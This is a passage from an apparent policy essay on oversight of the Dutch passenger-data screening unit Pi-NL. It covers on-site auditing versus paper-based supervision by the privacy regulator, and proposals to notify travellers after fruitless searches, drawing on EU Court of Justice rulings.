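Auditors also have to look at the work itself. Pi-NL's data protection officer can inspect all the unit's data and checks samples of it. The officer reports that the national privacy regulator, by contrast, supervises mainly from documents. Officials had repeatedly invited the regulator to see the work on site, but it did not visit in 2025. The officer has an interest in presenting the unit as open, but a regulator that relies on paperwork could easily miss a reviewer who approves every flag.

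Notifying passengers afterwards would help individuals more directly. The EU's Court of Justice already required a version of this in its 2017 opinion on the draft agreement with Canada. It said that passengers must be told individually about certain uses of their data once telling them would no longer jeopardise an investigation.

A border agency could go further by writing to Ana six months after a search that found nothing, to say whether a name match or a booking pattern had prompted it. She could then apply for a correction or ask an independent reviewer to examine the rule. A smuggler who had travelled without contraband to test the system would get the same letter, so the agency would have to keep the explanation general. In the Belgian case of 2022, the Court added that a judge hearing a challenge must be able to examine the criteria, and that the traveller must be able to as well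 unless state security is at risk. Travellers need to be told about a flag before they can make much use of that right.
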